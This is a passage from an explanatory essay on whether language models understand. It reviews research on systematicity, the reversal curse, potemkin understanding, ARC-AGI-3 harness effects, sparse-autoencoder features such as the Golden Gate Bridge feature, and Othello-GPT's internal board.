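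### Learning to be systematic

In 2023, Lake and Baroni kept a standard transformer but changed its training, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode used a different small invented language. The network received a few examples and had to interpret new expressions in the same language, so memorising any one language did not help.

Researchers compared the network with 25 people on the same kind of puzzle. In one language, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant repeating the preceding word's circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. People gave the systematic answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The network also made typical human mistakes, such as assuming that every word stands for exactly one circle.

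Critics reply that the network's success is brittle. Millière and Buckner report that these critics found it fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned. They also found that its answers depend on which label goes with which meaning, although a rule that repeats something three times should work whatever the label. The network also can't handle more repetitions than occurred in its training. These failures are serious by the standard of a symbolic system, which applies its rules without exception, but less so by the standard of people, who gave an unsystematic answer about one time in five. But matching the human score doesn't show that the network would fail where people do, and a person who can repeat something three times can usually repeat it four times.

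### Variable binding inside transformers

Behaviour alone can't settle which half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma applies, so researchers have looked inside networks for the mechanisms of a symbolic system. One essential mechanism is variable binding, which lets a program store a value under a name and find it again. After the lines "x = 5" and "y = x", a program can work out that y is 5, and the same procedure works for any names and numbers.

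Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Millière trained a transformer in 2025 to answer questions about short programs of this kind. The programs contained chains of up to four assignments, with other chains added as distractions. At first the network guessed. It then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and eventually it learned to follow the chains. The researchers changed activations to see the effects and found that particular attention heads passed values from one line to another. The network was using its vectors as a memory with addresses, and its procedure worked the same way for different variables and values.

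Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found a simpler kind of binding in actual language models in 2023. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok. The model adds the same tag vector to its representations of Alice and Paris, and a different one to those of Bob and Bangkok. When the researchers swapped the tags, the model's answers swapped too. Like Smolensky's tensor product, the tags keep the pairs apart, but the model adds vectors where he multiplies them.

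These results count against the claim that networks have no structured representations, but they only partly support the claim that networks implement a symbolic system. The network that learned to follow assignments trained only on that task, and the binding tags are one mechanism among many in a language model. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that a language model can form a general procedure for syllogisms, but that its knowledge of the world can override that procedure, for example when a valid argument leads to a conclusion that conflicts with what the model has learned. In a classical symbolic system, whether a rule applies does not depend on the content of the premises. When researchers find a recognisable algorithm in a network, the network usually matches it only approximately, which is closer to what Smolensky expected than to either half of the dilemma.

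Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, leave open whether language models have learned the formal structures that linguists describe. If models turned out to have learned formal rules, Futrell and Mahowald would count that as a striking success for the linguists who proposed those rules. But they think the success of language models so far gives more credit to the tradition that explains language by patterns of use, because the models come from that tradition.

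### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a failure that looks like an inability to combine ideas systematically. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer "Who is B?", a problem they named the reversal curse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description about 97% of the time. When they gave the name first, it almost never could, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

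The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but had trouble naming her son.

Next-token prediction is a plausible explanation for why a network can learn a fact in only one direction. If "Daphne Barrington" always comes before the film in the training text, training adjusts the weights to predict the film from her name, but not her name from the film. A database stores both items in one row, and a program can search either column. A network may need to learn the fact once in each direction, and an edit to one fact can similarly fail to change others that depend on it.

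The reversal curse affects facts that a model has stored in its weights. If the original sentence is in the prompt, models usually answer the reversed question correctly. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. It got almost no reversals right after fine-tuning on the invented facts, but nearly all of them right when the same facts were in the prompt. Fine-tuning also worked once the researchers had a model write out the implications of each fact, including its reversal, and added these to the training examples.

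The original celebrity test is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The phrase "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" now appears in a great deal of text discussing the paper, and a model that searches the web or reasons step by step can work around a fact it can't recall. A fair test would use new facts that appear in only one order and give the model no tools. The important finding for systematicity is that a model can understand a sentence and its reversal when it reads them in a prompt, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, yet be unable to use a fact it learned in one direction during training to answer a question in the other.

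### How systematic are people?

People have trouble with reversals too. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and someone who has learned vocabulary from German to English may struggle in the other direction. Still, a person who remembers hearing that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can normally say who directed it.

Human reasoning is also less uniform than the comparison with symbolic systems suggests. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with two possible completions. People chose the right one 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They did well when an event had its usual effect, but less well when a small change to the scenario prevented that effect. For changes of state, their accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. For example, most people know that soup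 on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but if the soup is on the table, many fail to conclude that it gets colder.

The content of a question affected people's answers even when it should have been irrelevant. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, the painting is still north of him. People got 58% of such questions right for nearby objects and 64% for distant places such as cities, though the same rule applies to both. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the errors. When the researchers repeated questions that a second group of 70 people had got wrong, these participants tended to make the same mistakes and sometimes defended them.

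Many language models did poorly on the same kinds of question as people. The model that best matched the human pattern, a version of Google's Gemma, got only 61% right. Studdiford and Lupyan also identified some units in the models that respond to the abstract structure of a scenario and others that respond to its particular content. By interfering with these units, they found that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the match with people. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, though they could test this by intervention only in the models.

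This evidence counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that people who can draw an inference in one case can draw inferences of the same form in others. It doesn't refute their central claim, because someone who gives the wrong answer about the painting still understands the sentence and could understand it with the painting and Ali exchanged. A conventional program with a rule for compass directions would treat the painting and the city alike. The strongest models in the study came closer to doing this than people did, with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. Their answers resembled human answers less than those of some weaker models did.

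## Do networks pass strict tests of understanding?

In 2023, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer wrote that AI researchers were split into two camps. One camp took language models' success on tests of language and reasoning as a sign that they at least partly understood what they read. The other held that these models could be fluent without understanding, because they had no experience or mental models of the world. That debate concerned models older than GPT-4. Researchers have since built stricter tests that should be hard to pass without understanding.

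### Misleading passes and failures

A model may score well on a test because it saw the questions in training, which researchers call contamination, or because it relied on a superficial cue. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a test in which the language model BERT had to choose which of two assumptions an argument needed. BERT got up to 77% right, three points below the average for untrained people. But certain words, such as "not", were more common in the right options. When Niven and Kao added altered copies of the questions so that these words no longer favoured either option, BERT did no better than guessing.

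Wrong answers can be misleading too. A model that miscounts the letters in a word may still be able to count, since it receives the word as one or two tokens rather than as letters. A network can also score worse than another even though it represents the subject internally just as well. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) compares networks trained on routes through a map. Smaller networks gave better answers than a large one, but the large one did about as well on tests of its internal map and better on a test of whether it used that map.

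### Defining a concept and applying it

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings follow the same patterns.

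They state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore have the right concept, but a network whose interpretation lies outside F could do the same and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that looked real only from the front. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but, when asked to use it, wrote lines that did not rhyme. It then correctly identified them as not rhyming.

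To measure how often models can define a concept but not apply it, the paper tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, which reduced the risk that the models had already seen them. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 27% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports this classification result as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing between two options.

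In a second test, each model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at applying concepts, and it failed 52% of the editing tasks. A model can therefore be self-consistent and still misapply a concept it defines correctly.

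In a third, automatic test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. The grades were wrong by the test's own standard about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. That inference is doubtful, since a wrong grade could also come from an arithmetic error or a badly worded question.

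Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, which is plausible for the rhymes but less certain in general. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier study in which people who could state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. So people who can define a concept correctly don't always apply it correctly either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by requiring some correct classifications as well as a definition, but the models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples.

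The main test used models from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the failure rates may be out of date. The formal argument doesn't depend on those rates and applies to any model whose mistakes differ from people's, even a much better one.

### From orbits to forces

Another kind of test examines what a network does with a new task. A few examples never determine the right answer for every other case, so any learner has to favour some ways of extending them over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few measurements of the force on a planet will try to explain them by mass and distance. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should do something similar.

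Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with an "inductive bias probe". They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions until it could predict the next position almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. They fine-tuned it on small sets of examples to predict other quantities, and checked whether its predictions depended on the planets' states, meaning their masses, positions and velocities. The predictions were often similar for planets in very different states and different for planets in similar states.

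They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. According to one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to the right law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

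The same researchers found a similar shortfall in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip pieces. Their networks almost always predicted a legal move. But when the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had apparently learned enough about the board to predict moves, which was all it was first trained to do. This knowledge still helped when the researchers trained transformers to say which player had more pieces. One that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started with random weights.

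These networks were small and specialised. Vafa and colleagues also tried a reduced version of the force test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had certainly been trained on text about Newton. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without being told that these ten numbers were forces. Each model's estimates for the remaining times were mostly poor, and none of the formulas recovered from them was Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and although it shows that the models didn't recognise when to use the law, they might still be able to use it if asked.

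Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the specialised network's failure to the form of its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, and the trained network had only a rough map of space. It could not measure distances accurately, so it could not work out the forces that depend on them.

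Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions it could use. They then examined it with probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. The table gives R² for the best probe, where 1 means that it could read the property perfectly:

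| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions appeared to work like Kepler, fitting an ellipse and continuing it. The network given two positions represented the force, as Newton would, but its predictions were less accurate. On Freeborn's account, the network given 100 positions would have some understanding of orbits, and the one given two would have more.

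This reply shows that a transformer can represent the force, but the researchers had to help it. They chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require only two. Their orbits also all had the same strength of attraction, so the network never had to learn the effect of mass. A probe shows only that information is present, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the network would use it when learning a new task, which was the point of the original experiment.

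Vafa and colleagues didn't test people, and most people would surely fail. Kepler described the orbits without knowing the law of gravitation. A network that fails this test may therefore understand as much about orbits as an educated person does, but it can't connect its predictions with the principle behind them, which a physics student would have learned from a teacher.

### Games without instructions

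The most direct way to prevent a model from relying on memory is to give it something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 consists of abstract, turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, scores each level by comparing the model's number of actions with that of a typical successful human player:

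score = (human actions / model actions)².

A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed ten scores 1%.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. A survey from the same month, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), took language models' poor results on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps" in their ability to explore and adapt. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's next flagship model scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

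A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the state of the game to the model, returns the model's moves to the game and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The weights were the same in both runs, so much of the original failure came from the harness.

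ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. These are some of the scores for GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
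| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later acknowledged that some press reports, including one of its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7%.

Which harness is fairer depends on the question. The Standard one treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games with it. But a person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also play badly, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions in which people played. It also contains no help with particular games, unlike the custom harness with which, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game when models scored almost nothing on the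 official test.

People do pass this test, but ARC Prize's claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games doesn't mean that everyone can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while other accounts give somewhat higher numbers. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two completed it, according to *VISTA* (2026). OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but *ARCANA* (2026), an independent test of visual analogies, shows a similar gap. In that test, 96% of the puzzles were each solved by at least two of the 80 student participants, but on average the participants' answers were right only 69% of the time.

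Astra therefore probably does better than the average person even with the Standard harness, if OpenAI's estimate also holds for the unpublished games. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but now says it no longer does, at least in these games.

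How Astra played is also evidence of understanding. It wrote down the rules and state of each game in a compact notation of its own. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", records a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate experiment where it could run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, such as a maze solver to which it later added combat rules. A lookup table or a simple cue could hardly produce such notes and programs for a new game. By Freeborn's standard, a short set of rules that correctly predicts what happens in a game is a good example of understanding.

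This conclusion has limits. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Developers can also train models on the public games and others like them, so the unpublished games may have been more familiar to Astra than to the human players. Still, the argument that networks don't understand because they can't learn the rules of new games looked strong in March 2026 but had lost its main evidence by September.

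### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Whether networks understand as people do also depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. But in the study of everyday reasoning described in the previous section, Studdiford and Lupyan found many mistakes that people and models share.

Some of these errors depend only on which word is missing. In the soup and stove example, most people could work out that the soup was on the table when told that it got colder, but many could not reason the other way round. Both people and models could work out where Ali must be if he pushes on a wagon and it moves, but they usually gave the wrong answer when asked what happens if he sits in the wagon and pushes on it. If a correct answer to one wording counted as a keystone, the people who failed the other wording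 would have a potemkin understanding of stoves and wagons.

Studdiford and Lupyan compared people with a version of Google's Gemma on 11 types of question in two wordings. People tended to be more accurate where the model more strongly preferred the right answer, with a correlation of 0.89. Shared habits of language don't fully explain the match, because people's answers still predicted those of the models after the researchers allowed for how common the word sequences were. A model's inconsistency is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks understanding, unless one is willing to say the same of people.

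However, the strongest models in that study resembled people less. *CogGym* (2026) made a broader comparison using published psychology experiments. In 15 of them, the original participants' average judgements agreed with those of new participants with an R² of 0.84, but with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro with an R² of only 0.62. Models tended to be too confident where people gave more graded answers. In experiments where one leading model differed from people, another usually did too, so switching to a different company's model would probably not close the gap.

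## Do networks form concepts and models of the world?

Test scores don't show how a network arrives at its answers, but researchers can also record every activation in the network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain. They have searched for internal states that work like concepts, and for groups of such states that together model some part of the world.

### Features and superposition

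A concept lets a person recognise one thing in many forms. Text may refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, by a description such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", or in Korean, and much the same facts are relevant each time. A network that connects these references can therefore predict the next token better. Beckmann and Queloz add that a network will learn to distinguish this bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction improves its predictions.

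According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes such a distinction as a feature, which is a direction in its activations. Let x be the list of activations at one layer, and let d be the feature's direction, with length one. The strength of the feature is x · d, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to need far more features than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has units because their directions are only nearly at right angles. The features therefore interfere with one another. For example, a layer of two units might use (1, 0) as the direction for "bridge" and (0, 1) for "island". If the network adds "tunnel" at (0.6, 0.8), a text about a tunnel also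 registers as 0.6 of a bridge and 0.8 of an island.

Two dimensions are too few for this to work, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01. Few features are relevant to any one text, and the network's activation functions can suppress weak signals, so a little interference does limited harm. Superposition is still a working hypothesis. If it is right, it explains why a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things, and why researchers learn little from studying one unit alone.

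A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here b is a fixed vector, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. If every direction has length one, training minimises

(squared error of the sum) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

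where λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so most of them stay at zero. Nobody specifies the features in advance. In a conventional program a programmer chooses the name of a variable, whereas here researchers read the texts that activate a feature and infer what it stands for.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

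*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active for any one token. The features also differed from the network's own units. In a smaller autoencoder, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in an earlier layer.

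One feature responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers entered the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature was the most active in every example they showed. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text.

To measure how specific the feature was, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages that activated it. The passages that activated it strongly nearly all referred to the bridge. Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions also activated it, but more weakly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes, objects that the feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active, so its name gives a false sense of security.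 Templeton and colleagues accept that features become less specific as they weaken, but reply that the strongest activations affect behaviour most. The name therefore describes only the feature's strongest activations.

The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model wrote. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answers that it has none, but with the feature amplified it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version altered in this way. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's answers to other questions began to focus on the bridge too.

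This shows that the direction can cause the model to talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because no normal text drives the feature to ten times its maximum. Features for computer code provide a better test because the right answer is clear. One responded to functions that add numbers. It also responded to a function that only called another function, if that other function performed addition. When the researchers asked the model for the output of a multiplication function on 1 and 2, it normally answered 2. With the addition feature amplified, it answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum. A feature that responded only to the plus sign would not explain both results.

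Beckmann and Queloz treat such features as the basis of conceptual understanding, the lowest of their three tiers. The features resemble concepts in that they link different appearances of one thing and affect what the model writes about it. But many features match no human concept, and the autoencoder's reconstructions leave up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Later studies found that an autoencoder can split one feature into several or produce features that are only statistical artefacts.

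### Tests for a representation

Engineers often use "representation" for any activation that correlates with something in the input. By the stricter standard described earlier, an activation is a representation only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the activation can be wrong.

Researchers use a probe to test whether a model's activations contain some information, and an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, to test whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. Suppose a probe can detect from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If removing this information makes the model choose verbs that don't agree with their subjects, the model was using it.

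Researchers can use the same probe to look for the cause of an error. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" at that moment. Researchers can shift the activations towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the verb then becomes singular, the mistake probably occurred because the activations represented the subject as plural.

A world model has to represent how things are related as well as individual facts. Millière and Buckner define it minimally as a representation that preserves the structure of some domain and on which the system's success depends. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", give a more formal criterion. Imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives pictures from a camera. Let w be the state of the living room, α(w) the picture, and f₁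 the first part of the network's calculation. The network contains a world model φ, such as the robot's place on a floor plan, if a simple function g can read it from the activations:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

The function g must be simple because a complicated one could compute the floor plan by itself. There must also be no equally simple way to read the floor plan directly from the picture. On this account, good performance is not enough to show that a network has learned a model, since a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table.

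### Othello-GPT

The best-known test case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. The researchers did not give the network the rules or the board. A token represented each of the 60 playable squares, with nothing to indicate which squares were neighbours.

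After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers trained another network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The second network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

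#### Information about the board

The researchers next trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only compare the activations with fixed directions, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network came partly from what that network had learned.

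In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled discs "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes then read the squares with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the original labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so whose disc it is matters more than its colour. This result weakens the objection that the board is present in the network only in the sense that jet streams are present in a climate simulation, where a suitable classifier could find them although nothing in the program represents them explicitly.

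Othello-GPT also seems to satisfy the requirement that the network learned its model. The empty squares are almost trivial to work out from the list of moves, since discs never leave the board. But a disc's colour depends on every capture since it was placed, and in general no linear function of the moves can compute it.

Some evidence suggests that the network also preserves the layout of the board. Beckmann and Queloz reduced the probes' directions to two dimensions and found that neighbouring squares had neighbouring directions, which reproduced the grid. A conventional program might store the squares at arbitrary memory addresses and use a separate rule to find their neighbours. However, the original researchers found a fainter grid in an untrained network, so the probing method may produce part of the pattern. Beckmann and Queloz also did not test whether the network uses this layout.

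#### Changing the board inside the network

Both teams altered the network's internal board state to find out whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues gradually adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe detected a different disc on one square. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. If the network relies on its internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

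The table shows the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves the network predicted and legal moves it missed. The baseline compares the network's original predictions with the altered board.

| Change | Probe | Baseline errors | Errors after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour a disc, possible position | Nonlinear | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Recolour a disc, impossible position | Nonlinear | 2.59 | 0.06 |
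| Recolour a disc | Linear | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Linear | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible positions are the strongest evidence. No legal game could lead to them, so they can't have appeared in the network's training. The network still produced the right moves, so it must have been applying something like the rules to its internal board.

The interventions also show how the network's internal board state can be wrong. When it has a white disc where the real board has a black one, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the real game. Calling this an error is easier to justify than it is for words about cities, because the moves completely determine the board and training favored internal states that helped the network track it. A stricter test would check whether the probe also finds a wrong square each time the network makes one of its rare illegal moves without intervention.

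These results don't conflict with the mistakes that Vafa and colleagues found when they fine-tuned similar networks to reconstruct the board. A probe shows what a trained classifier can extract from the activations, but it doesn't show how the network would use them in a new task.

#### The end of the game

The network doesn't always compute the state of the board before it predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which they could read the whole board with the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read, and this became more common towards the end. By then a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square is next to certain discs.

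Beckmann and Queloz take this to mean that the network relies less on its board late in the game and switches to simpler methods when they suffice. But it may not switch entirely. When Nanda and colleagues altered the board in late positions, the network still followed the altered version, with only 0.11 errors on average, so it seems to use the board and the simpler methods side by side.

Othello-GPT also does not appear to use its board as a human player would. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that it plays out possible sequences of moves to find a good move. It had no need to, since it was trained to make legal moves, not to win. The predictions of a version trained on championship games may reflect more than which moves are legal, since they depended on squares all over the board, whereas the original network's depended mainly on the squares that made a move legal.

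### Evidence from large language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the board layout could be recovered with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and that the models learned very similar features of the board. The original result therefore extends beyond one small network, although this study also tested only Othello.

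Researchers have also studied what language models learn from ordinary text. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues found a feature for eyes that responded to the word in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)", and to lines of code that draw an eye. Other researchers found features that track how confident a model is in its answer or in its knowledge about someone. These results make it hard to argue that the models register only which words occur together. But the results are mostly evidence of concepts, and a world model also needs the relations between concepts.

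Geography is one of the clearer candidates for a real-world model. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama-2. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of the world, since people tend to mention nearby places together. The network may therefore have picked up its map from the text rather than constructed it. This makes the map weaker evidence than Othello-GPT's board, which the network had to work out from a list of moves, though it doesn't make the map false or useless. Millière and Buckner still consider it controversial whether language models use the structure of the real world in the way Othello-GPT uses its board.

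Researchers have also looked for a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. An early probe seemed to find one, but the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes did worse than guessing on negations of the same statements. The probes may have detected something that only correlated with truth in their training examples, such as being a simple affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

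*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews the later results. Samuel Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models have a clearer truth direction, which works across different sets of statements. They could make a model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false, by changing its activations along this direction. Another group found two relevant directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Researchers still dispute how far models use these directions when they answer questions, and there is no consensus that models have beliefs.

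Some recent studies trace how several features work together, for example when a model has to end the second line of a couplet with a rhyme. To do this, researchers replace parts of the model with simpler components that imitate them and have far fewer active features. How well the findings apply to the original model depends on how accurately these components imitate it.

### Objections to the internal evidence

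An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the rules and the list of moves fully determine the state of the board. The wider world is open-ended, and text about it is incomplete and often wrong. Beckmann and Queloz therefore compare Othello-GPT to the fruit flies that biologists study. Othello-GPT shows that predicting the next token can produce a world model, which some critics had doubted, but it doesn't show that a language model has a world model of economics or cooking.

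A probe may find information that a network never uses. The interventions on Othello-GPT are good evidence that it does use the information, because small changes had specific and predictable effects. Interventions are weaker evidence when researchers have to push a feature far beyond its normal range.

Even a successful probe depends on the researchers' choice of labels. In the board-game study, the first linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the pieces as black or white, but they could check other labels against the exact position. Friedman and Duede warn that a probe for truth might equally be detecting what is reasonable or what experts widely believe, and that most collections of test sentences would not distinguish between these possibilities.

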